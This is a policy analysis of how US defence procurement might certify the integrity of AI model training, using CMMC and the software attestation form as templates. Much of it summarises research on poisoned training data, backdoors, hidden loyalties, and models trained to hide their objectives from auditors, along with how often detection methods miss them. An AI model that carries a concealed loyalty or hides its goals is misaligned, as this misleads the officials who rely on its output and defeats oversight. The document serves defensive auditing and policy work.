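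The section also requires the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. The department must tailor the requirements narrowly to each contractor's work, so that a company that only hosts a model need not follow rules written for one that trains models. Congress did not set a standard for weighing speed against security, so a department that valued speed highly enough could comply with very modest requirements.

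AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) contains an order for a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) covers the assessment of the models themselves.

| Section | What the department must produce | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A security policy for the AI it uses, and a review of its current practices | Policy by 16 June 2026; report on the review by 31 August 2026 |
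| 1513 | A security framework for the AI it acquires, followed by contract rules | Status update to Congress by 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework or the rules |
| 1533 | A standard framework for assessing AI models | Framework by 1 June 2027; assessments of major systems by 1 January 2028 |

Section 1513 is mainly about process claims, since it calls for contractors to follow good security practices. Section 1533 comes closer to the other two kinds of claim, because its framework must include requirements for documenting how a model was developed and procedures for testing it. But the department has to assess only "major" systems, which among other conditions must have at least 500 users a year. A summary-writing model that served 40 senior analysts would not qualify, however much influence those analysts had. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold similarly note in *The NDAA* (2026) that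 some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

Section 6601 of the act, which is separate from the Defense Department's procurement rules, also directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). That guidance could supply some of the technical content that CMMC lacks, although it would address threats from foreign states rather than from a model's own developers.

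### What the department had delivered by December 2026

By early December 2026 the department appeared to have published neither the Section 1513 framework nor a draft of the contract rules. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted in the summer that the deadline for the status update had passed. The update was due to congressional committees, which do not have to release it, so the lack of a public version does not prove that the department missed the deadline. The same is true of the report due under Section 1512 at the end of August.

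A slow start would not be surprising, because CMMC also took years to complete (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). Almost six years passed between the act that ordered it and the first contracts under the present rules. At the same pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments did not repeal or amend Section 1513. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* emphasises that the suspension changed only how and when outsiders would certify contractors. When Congress passed the act, outside assessment was less than a year away, but an AI framework added to CMMC as it stood in December 2026 would rest on self-assessment, a yearly affirmation and occasional government checks.

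Officials also have reason to wait, because the department may soon redesign the scheme they are supposed to extend. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Davies, the chief information officer, wants CMMC to become more dynamic and has cited advanced AI threats as a reason security still matters. More frequent checks would suit a model that its supplier retrains every month.

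The department could ask more of AI suppliers before the redesign is complete. Greenberg Traurig notes that programme managers may still require additional cybersecurity protections during the suspension, where law and regulation allow. The officials buying the summary-writing model might therefore be able to require a second person to approve edits to the training data, though they may choose not to. Adding such clauses contract by contract would also leave suppliers facing different demands in each one.

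The administration's direction makes demanding rules unlikely for now. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memorandum that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold contrast this statement with the balance that Section 1513 requires. In June a presidential memorandum ordered the department to update its purchasing so it could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that an executive order the same month rejected the idea that security requires a licensing regime for AI development.

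Some evidence points the other way. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, identifies the security of AI systems as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, and Hegseth has included secure use in the department's definition of responsible AI. That agreement probably covers protecting models from foreign hackers, but it is less clear that it covers checking whether an American developer altered its own model.

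The defence act for fiscal 2027 may not settle the matter either. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). The cyber subcommittee's part of that bill, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Its sections 1512 and 1513 are unrelated to the sections with those numbers in the 2026 act.

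The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its version lists security standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and the proposed CMMC grants for small companies. Neither committee's summary mentions changing Section 1513 of the 2026 act. In early December, leaders of the two chambers were close to releasing the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

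The incident-reporting programme could help indirectly. If analysts reported that a model kept softening its summaries of one official's conduct, the department could use the programme to collect and compare their reports. But it would learn of the problem only if somebody noticed it after the model was in use.

### The form that software companies signed

The Secure Software Development Attestation Form is the nearest precedent for a signed claim about how a company made a digital product. It grew out of an attack, discovered in 2020, on SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. Russian hackers broke into the system that assembled the company's software and inserted a backdoor into an update, which up to 18,000 customers downloaded. The update carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the hackers had altered it before the company signed it.

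The government responded by asking suppliers about their methods. An executive order in 2021 led to a September 2022 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum told agencies to get a statement from each software producer that it followed secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final form for these statements in March 2024.

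The producer's chief executive signed, or an employee whom the chief executive had chosen and who had authority to bind the company. The form warned that a wilfully false statement could be a crime. In substance, the signer attested that the company:

- developed and built the software in secure environments, with measures such as separated systems, monitored access and multifactor authentication
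- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy
- kept records of where its own code and other companies' components came from, as far as feasible
- checked for vulnerabilities before each release and had a way for outsiders to report them

These are process claims, though the item about where the code came from comes closer to a record claim. Nobody had to state that the software contained no backdoor. The phrases "good-faith effort" and "to the greatest extent feasible" made the form easier for an honest executive to sign than a CMMC affirmation, which has no such qualifiers, but they also left buyers unable to tell how much effort the company had made.

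The form differed from CMMC in several other ways that matter for AI. It covered off-the-shelf commercial software, including the most widely sold products. It excluded software that agencies obtained for free, which would probably have left out many openly available AI models. A company could sign for a single product or for everything it made, and a company-wide statement provides very little information about a particular model. The signer also promised to tell agencies if the statement stopped being true, a duty similar to one that the Defense Department dropped from its CMMC contract rule.

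A company that could not attest to every practice could identify the ones it did not follow, describe what it did instead and submit a plan for improvement. If the agency found this satisfactory and OMB granted an extension, the agency could continue to use the software. A similar option could let an AI developer with incomplete records of its training data admit the gap without losing the sale.

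Under the software form, a company could also submit an outside assessment in place of the signed attestation. The assessor had to be certified under FedRAMP, the cloud approval scheme, or approved in writing by the agency. This let a company pay for an assessment if its executives were nervous about signing, though a smaller company could still sign to save money. CMMC, by contrast, requires an affirmation even after an outside assessment.

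The government never established whether the signed forms were accurate. In January 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that would have required suppliers to send CISA supporting evidence. CISA would have checked the evidence and referred any statement that failed the check to the Justice Department. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before they took effect.

On 23 January 2026 OMB issued memorandum M-26-05, which ended the government-wide requirement by withdrawing the 2022 memorandum and a later one that had amended it. OMB called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also objected that a uniform policy had kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what assurance to demand, and may still ask suppliers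 to sign the form.

OMB had a point about uniformity, because a payroll program and a model that drafts intelligence summaries do not need the same assurance. The complaint that the policy was unproven is weaker, since the administration had itself cancelled the checks that might have shown whether it worked. As with the CMMC suspension six months later, the government withdrew the requirement before measuring its effect. In this case it also dropped the signature, which cost far less than a C3PAO's visit.

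The decision leaves the Defense Department free to write its own form for AI, but copying the software form would not have stopped the engineer. She worked in a secure environment, used no untrusted components and introduced no vulnerability that a scanner could find. The form did not require anyone to read what an authorized developer had written, or mention training data.

NIST published better material in July 2024 with SP 800-218A, which adapts its secure development practices to AI models. These include checking training data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. An executive who signed a form based on that document would have to state that somebody had examined the 20,000 summaries, and the engineer would have had to doctor them well enough to get past that person.

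## What an outside assessor could establish about how a model was trained

An executive who signed a form about training data would be relying on what the developer's own staff reported. An outside assessor could check some of those claims more fully than others. Checking that a second person approves every change to the training data is about as easy as checking a password rule. Confirming that a model was trained on the stated data is harder, although researchers have built methods that work on small models. Nobody can yet confirm that a model has no hidden loyalty.

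### Inspecting the training process

An assessor could examine a training process with the same methods C3PAOs use on networks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties, recommends most of the controls below.

| Control | What it should ensure | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Only people whose jobs require it can change data or code | Compare the list of accounts with people's jobs, then watch someone outside the list try to edit a training file |
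| Two-person approval | Nobody can change training data alone | Ask an engineer to edit an example and see whether the system holds the edit for a colleague |
| Change logs | Every change leaves a trace | Have someone make a harmless edit, find it in the log, and ask an administrator to try to delete the entry |
| Separation of duties | No one person controls the data, the filters and the release of the model | Interview staff and compare their answers with the permissions on their accounts |
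| Data filters | Software removes known kinds of poisoned material | Plant a few samples that the filters ought to catch |
| Release checks | The model in use is the one the company approved | Hash the model in use and compare the result with the hash of the approved version |

These tests would have shown that one engineer at the supplier of the summary-writing model could edit training examples on her own. A second approver would have helped only if that person read her edits.

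Careless review is hard to detect. Software can check that every entry in a log names a second person, but an assessor would have to judge, for a sample of changes, whether that person really read them. If reviewers had approved one change in 20 without reading it, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such change about 95% of the time, but if they had done so for only one in 1,000, it would include one about 6% of the time.

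Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who need particular scrutiny. A chief executive may be able to override a security control, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it. The assessor therefore has to find out who can switch off the approval rule, and whether switching it off leaves a record that the same person cannot erase.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the controls would slow developers down. Dividing the data filters among separate teams, so that no single insider understands them all, also concentrates power in the few people who still see the whole system.

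An assessor would need to see more than a C3PAO does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for access to training processes, governance records, staff and information on how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records could be especially useful, because a training run the developer left out of its account would still have used many chips. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. However, Brundage and colleagues do not think auditors can yet rule out serious deception by a developer.

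No accepted standard tells an assessor which controls a developer must have, but several published ones cover part of the ground:

- *NIST SP 800-53*, the catalogue from which NIST drew CMMC's requirements, includes two-person authorization of changes, integrity checks, and logs on media that nobody can overwrite. An assessor would have to decide how controls for ordinary information systems apply to training data.
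- *NIST SP 800-218A*, the guidance on secure AI development, does not break its practices into objectives like the 320 that CMMC assessors use.
- *ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard for managing AI, already supports certification. It expects a company to have a process for recording where its data came from, but leaves the company a lot of freedom over what that process is.
- *SLSA*, an industry framework for software, grades how reliably a producer can show what went into a finished program. Its authors had ordinary programs in mind, not training runs that last for months.

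Banerjee and Aarne argue that there is no framework for integrity equivalent to the one that RAND, a research institute, published for preventing the theft of AI models. They want NIST to write a voluntary standard with three levels, each designed to withstand a stronger attacker. The weakest attacker would be a group of about 10 people with up to $1 million, and the strongest would be a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.

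### How little poisoned data is enough

A developer's controls may have to stop a very small amount of bad material. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

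The backdoor took hold in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not take hold with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers poisoned the later, smaller stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In a separate test, further training on clean text weakened a different backdoor only slowly.

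Filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop so few poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne consider a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. If a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much of it, but that would still be only about 0.0003 per cent of the training data.

The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor, and a loyalty is harder to train. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to plant a backdoor with one fixed trigger and one fixed response. They needed about 60,000 conversations to train a narrow loyalty, which made the model encourage extremists whose actions would help a particular politician. If that difference holds more widely, anyone who plants a loyalty has to leave far more material for a reviewer to find.

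A simple slant needs much less data. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used examples from a pool of 592 poisoned ones to teach models to write negatively about one famous person whenever he came up. All six models they tried learned the slant, which appeared in 55 to 100 per cent of relevant answers. The engineer who doctored a few hundred summaries to protect one official attempted something very similar.

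### Checking the record of a training run

In principle, a verifier can settle a record claim by starting from the same point, running the same code on the same data and seeing whether the same model comes out. But repeating a whole training run costs as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper method, and later researchers have built on it or measured their own methods against it. It works in four steps:

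1. Before training, the developer hashes every item of data, as CMMC contractors hash their evidence. It then hashes the whole list of results, together with a number it has chosen, to produce a single value called the seed.
2. The seed fixes the model's random starting parameters and the order in which the training program presents the data.
3. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints. To protect its secrets, it could at first give the verifier only the hashes of the data and checkpoints, and supply the files later on a secure computer.
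4. Afterwards, the verifier recomputes the seed, runs quick tests on every segment between two checkpoints, and repeats the training for a few segments to see whether it arrives at nearly the same parameters.

The seed can be written as

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of data, r is the developer's chosen number, and ∘ means joining values end to end. Changing one character in one item produces a different seed, and with it a different starting point and a different order. This makes it very hard for a dishonest developer to train on one set of data and later construct another that appears to lead to the same model.

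The quick tests rely on a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues discovered. For a short time after training on a piece of text, a model predicts that text unusually well. The researchers measure the effect for an item d at a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the size of the model's prediction errors. The score usually peaks at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the item, and then fades. If a verifier finds no peak where the record predicts one, the developer probably did not train on that text at that point. Running the new tests on 1 per cent of the data costs about 1.3 per cent as much as the original training, before the verifier repeats any segments.

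Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, saving 18 checkpoints during training. The tests exposed a record that spliced two training runs together and one that contained invented checkpoints. They also detected missing data, even when the developer had left out only 5 per cent of a segment.

Extra data was harder to find, because a verifier cannot test for text it hasn't been told about. It sometimes showed up as an unusually large change in the parameters, and repeating that segment of training then confirmed it. But repeating segments takes a lot of compute. With 18 segments, repeating two chosen at random would take about a ninth of the compute used for the whole run, and would catch a single altered segment only one time in nine.

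Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a false record could pass if the developer made a modest addition to a few segments or a small direct change to the parameters. Either could plant a backdoor. Their method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can list that data in advance. This is a large gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training.

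Two ordinary chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these differences can build up over a training run until the final parameters differ. A verifier who repeats a segment of the run must therefore accept a near match, so a small deliberate change could go undetected.

### Records made while the model trains

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses the problem of added data with a program that records every update to the model as it happens. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the parameters before and after the update, along with a hash of the data. The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can later remove or replace an entry without breaking the chain. It also repeats a random 1 per cent of updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change.

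Liu and Sharma tested this method on models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. It almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the amount was large enough for effective poisoning. The method of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect additions in the same tests. Recording slowed training by up to 19 per cent and increased memory use by up to 11 per cent. The same slowdown could add $19 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

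The random checks work best against changes that affect many updates. If 250 updates each contained an undeclared document, repeating a random 1 per cent of all updates would catch at least one of the 250 about 92 times in 100, but a single false update would nearly always go undetected. Souly and colleagues suspect, however, that a model has to be trained on poisoned material in a number of separate updates before it learns a backdoor. If so, an effective attack would usually give the verifier several chances to find it, and the verifier could improve the odds by repeating a larger share of updates.

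The method's main weakness is that the recording program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge the program's output or alter its code without breaking the record. That may be reasonable for the use they mainly have in mind, which is academics showing that their results are genuine. It is riskier to assume this of an AI company whose chief executive has ordered a hidden loyalty in its model and can assign skilled engineers to defeat the program.

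A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was carried out correctly without revealing the inputs. A developer could use one to show a buyer that it had followed the agreed training rules while keeping its data private, and the buyer would not have to trust the developer's machine. With the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a developer that swapped in an unapproved training example, skipped an update or changed the settings would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof.

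Such proofs are still far too slow for large models. Liu and Sharma cite an earlier system that needed a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, while the largest models have at least tens of thousands of times as many. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives estimates for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the researchers measured separate operations on made-up data and added up the results, so nobody has proved a full training run at that size by this method. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with the adaptation of existing models, because a developer can leave the original model fixed and train only a small addition. That would suit the many small firms that adapt a model for one customer.

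Special hardware might eventually record how a model was trained. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that would keep verifiable records of what AI chips did. In principle, such records could show that a developer trained a model to follow a published "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. Doing this without revealing the developer's secrets is still an open problem.

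### Reading the data that the record identifies

A training record can be complete and accurate even when the model is disloyal, as the doctored summaries showed, so someone has to examine the data the record lists.

Lamerton and Roger did this for their narrow loyalty using an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read 100 random conversations from each set of training data and rated how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the three top-rated conversations was. These numbers are very small, but one confirmed poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

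A sample of 100 would almost certainly miss 250 poisoned documents scattered through billions of pages, so a reviewer would have to screen everything. Screening also depends on poisoned material looking suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne point to experiments in which it looked harmless, and they know of no way to detect several of these kinds of poisoning. A review that finds nothing is therefore good evidence against crude poisoning, but much weaker evidence against poisoning by a careful insider who knows how the company screens its data.

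### Searching the finished model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the 2025 experiment that most resembles an assessment. Samuel Marks, of the AI developer Anthropic, and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to please the automated grader that scores a model's answers during training, even where the grader had odd preferences that no user would share. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described these preferences. They then trained it to exploit some of them, and finally to conceal that it was doing so.

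Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data and examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about its objective did not work under realistic conditions.

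The result suggests that an assessor should insist on seeing the model's parameters and training data. But it comes from four teams and one model. The teams knew they were looking for something worrying, and they had training data that nobody had tried to hide.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success.

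The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent's average success rate across the tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped less than the best conversational tools, which seems to contradict the result from the human teams. One explanation is that the agent used the internal tools poorly, since it sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the stronger models now available may do better. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the agent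 would have wrongly reported one in a model without any.

The evidence is more discouraging for a loyalty to one person. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to have a narrow loyalty to one politician, then gave testers increasing amounts of information about it. Using five standard questioning techniques, testers who did not know the politician's name never detected the loyalty, even when they knew the circumstances in which it appeared. Once they knew the name, direct questions exposed it in up to 17 per cent of attempts. That fell to 3 per cent or less when the researchers mixed the poisoned data with a much larger amount of ordinary data.

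Even a success rate of 17 per cent is useful, because an assessor can ask the same questions dozens of times and needs only a few revealing answers. An assessor could list likely beneficiaries, such as the developer's chief executive, its main shareholders and senior officials, and test for each. But testing every combination of plausible person and plausible circumstance would quickly become impractical. Methods that examine the model's parameters might do better, but Lamerton and Roger did not try them.

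### Where backdoor detection stands

Researchers have made more progress with backdoors, at least when the assessor has the model's parameters. A scanner from Microsoft prompts a model to repeat training examples it has memorized, and looks for phrases that behave like triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had up to 14 billion parameters, and each backdoor produced a fixed output. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since the true rate could be as high as one in five.

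Hughes and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the assessor knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for and has the model's parameters, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison. They built about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they tried the real trigger and about 24,000 random word fragments to see which set off the misbehaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases.

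That result makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had made sure that the trigger was on the list. The method also produced many false leads. In one model, 97 per cent of the random fragments changed the answer, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. The models that disparaged one famous person had no trigger word to find, so an assessor would have had to suspect already that this person was the target. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

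Comparing two models can make hidden behaviour much easier to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that concerned an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 outputs without a prompt, and only one related to the obsession. A person reading the outputs could easily have missed that one, but it stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with that of a second model. A developer that kept verified checkpoints could give an assessor earlier versions of the model to compare, so good records might also help to test claims about the model's behaviour.

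Work on small models continues to improve. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reports that a backdoor's trigger phrase can be read from the weights of a fine-tuned model. The models answered about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly with or without the backdoor, so a normal quality test would not have revealed the backdoor.

By December 2026, an assessor with access to a model's parameters had a good chance of finding a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase if the model was small or medium-sized. No published method could reliably detect a hidden loyalty, and nobody had shown that any of these methods worked on the largest commercial models.

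A search that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 2 in every 100 models have one. If a search succeeded as often as the best tool in AuditBench and never flagged a model without one, finding nothing would lower the chance of a hidden loyalty to a little under 1 in 100. If it succeeded only as often as the tools did on the hardest models, the chance would still be about 1.6 in 100.

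| Claim | Access needed | Best current evidence | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: nobody could change the training data alone | The developer's accounts, logs, premises and staff | Direct tests of each control, as in CMMC, but with no accepted standard | Two people working together, an executive who can override the controls, or an original model that was already disloyal |
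| Record: this model came from this data and code | The data, code, settings and checkpoints, or a recording program that runs during training | Signed records of training for models of up to 2 billion parameters, by Liu and Sharma | A few small undeclared changes, a forged recording program, or poisoned material in the declared data |
| Behaviour: the model has no backdoor with a fixed trigger | The parameters, and preferably an earlier version of the model | Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41 poisoned models | Triggers that are not a fixed phrase, and backdoors in much larger models |
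| Behaviour: the model has no hidden loyalty | The parameters, the training data and a list of likely beneficiaries | Three of four teams found a hidden objective in one model, but questioning alone did not reveal the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted unless testers knew whom it served | A loyalty to someone the assessor did not suspect, or one that appears only in circumstances the assessor did not test |

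## A tiered scheme for AI training claims, and the arguments about it

A certification scheme modelled on CMMC would have to require different evidence at different levels, because an assessor can check some claims about training far better than others. CMMC sets its levels mainly by the sensitivity of the information a contractor holds. For AI, it makes more sense to set them by how much harm a disloyal model could do in a particular job, since the same model might draft invitations in one office and defend a network in another.

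### An illustrative scheme

The three tiers in the table illustrate how the Defense Department might do this. Neither the department nor Congress has proposed them.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The supplier | An outside assessor | Government assessors, once an outside assessor has finished the tier 2 checks |
| Uses covered | Routine work that a person reads before acting on it, such as drafting letters | Work that shapes officials' decisions, such as summarising intelligence or comparing bids | Work in which the model acts without a person approving each step, such as defending a military network |
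| Claim signed | Named controls governed who could change the training data and code | The tier 1 claim, and this exact model came from the listed data, code and starting model | The tier 2 claims, and staff searched this model for backdoors and loyalties by the listed methods, with the stated results |
| Evidence kept for six years | List of people with access, log of changes, hash of the model | Also hashes of all training data, checkpoints, and a signed record made during training | Also a sealed copy of the model, the data itself, an account of the computing power used, and every test with its result |
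| What triggers a new affirmation | A new starting model or major version, and otherwise each year | Any change to the model's parameters | Any change to the parameters, or to the model's standing instructions, filters or tools |

The summary-writing model would fall in tier 2, because analysts rely on it for reports they have no time to read. Its supplier would have to get a second person's approval for every edited summary, hash all 20,000 examples and send the hashes to the department. An outside assessor would test the approval rule, read a sample of the edits and repeat part of the training. An official would then sign for that version of the model.

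If the supplier retrained the model every month, the official would sign 12 times a year. The assessor could check the records of two or three randomly chosen versions a year, and repeat the full assessment only when the supplier changed its starting model or training method.

A looser trigger would cost less but be hard to justify, because a few hundred examples can be enough to slant a model. Legislators have also had to decide which changes count. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines "material modification" and "substantial modification" separately, according to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Comparing hashes for the tier 2 trigger avoids any argument about what counts as material.

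A hash of the parameters would miss some changes, though. Many AI products give the model a page of standing instructions before each conversation, and a supplier could, without any training, slip in a line telling it to go easy on a certain official. Tier 3 would require a new affirmation for such changes. Tier 2 would only require the supplier to log them, because suppliers often make too many for an official to sign for each one.

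The scheme differs from CMMC in several ways. An official could answer "could not determine" for a particular control and leave the buyer to decide whether that was acceptable. The head of training would sign alongside the affirming official, because that person is more likely to know what happened. Both would have to tell the department promptly if their statement stopped being true. Off-the-shelf models would not be exempt, and a supplier that adapted another company's model would have to attach that company's own affirmation. If the other company refused, the supplier would have to say so, and the department could not use the model for tier 3 work.

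The tier 3 claim covers what people searched for and what they found. No tier would include a signed statement that the model has no hidden loyalty.

### How the tiers compare with AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. They said their cost estimates had very high uncertainty.

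| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online connection, some internal documents, and written statements from the company | Limited. The auditor can find glaring faults but takes much on trust | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs and data, computing records, and staff interviews | Moderate. The auditor can find negligence and selective reporting, but not sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
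| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | High. The auditor can find most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, tests of the hardware and inspections at short notice | Very high. The auditor can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

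Tier 1 falls below the AAL scale because it involves no outsider. Tier 2 is closest to AAL-2, although an AAL-2 audit also covers the company's wider safety practices. An auditor at AAL-2 assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A tier 2 assessment could therefore catch an engineer who acted alone, but it might well miss a loyalty that executives ordered and several employees helped to hide.

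Tier 3 would need at least AAL-3 for that, and probably AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The department could write the rules for tier 3 now, but its assessors could not yet carry out all the checks those rules would require.

The paper also warns that an auditor can be right about a developer's best-known model and wrong about the one in use, because developers keep many versions at once, including some made for particular customers. A company could submit its public model for audit and deliver a disloyal variant to the Pentagon. An AAL-2 auditor would guard against this by taking a statistical signature of the audited model's behaviour and comparing it with the deployed model's. If the department has its own copy of the model file, comparing hashes is simpler.

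Brundage and colleagues would check faster-changing things more often. Auditors would look at management once or twice a year and review each new release or serious incident, while software would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, also argue for continuing evaluation instead of occasional tests. The illustrative tiers include yearly checks and checks after each update, but no continuous monitoring. Adding it at tier 2 might have exposed the doctored summaries, if the software had compared how the model treated different officials over several months.

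For a small firm that adapts a model for one office, even an AAL-1 audit might cost more than the contract was worth.

### The argument in five premises

The case for using CMMC as a template rests on five premises:

1. The buyer cannot check the claim for itself.
2. The person who signs can find out whether it is true.
3. A written standard separates a pass from a fail.
4. Competent and independent assessors exist.
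5. The authorities are likely to discover and punish false statements.

If all five hold, a signature backed by an assessment gives the buyer good reason to believe the claim.

The only reason the Pentagon cannot check CMMC contractors itself is that there are so many of them. With AI, it would have difficulty checking even a single supplier, because it cannot judge the supplier's training data and model from outside.

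Perhaps the department should do the assessments itself, since so few companies train the leading models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five, and argues that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. The argument is persuasive for those five companies, but less so for the many firms that adapt their models. The institute also warns of a danger in relying on government capacity. It reviewed a framework that requires a federal agency to evaluate each model before release but lets the developer go ahead if the agency misses a deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined.

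The signer can find out whether CMMC's requirements have been met and whether process claims about AI training are true. The signer can also verify record claims if the developer kept good records, but cannot verify behaviour claims.

Even process claims may become harder to support. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that advocates of regulation worry that developers' AI systems are doing more of the work on their own and are less transparent about their reasoning. If AI agents write and filter most of the training data, an official who asks why an example changed may learn only that an agent changed it. An agent with a hidden loyalty might even pass that loyalty on to the next model. The developer could log everything its agents do, probably more completely than it can log what people do, and require a person to approve the changes.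 But nobody can carefully read 10,000 edits a day, so an honest affirmation would have to state what share of the changes a person had read.

CMMC has 320 assessment objectives, but AI training integrity has no equivalent. The Defense Department's assessment framework for AI models, due in June 2027, may fill part of the gap. It must include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

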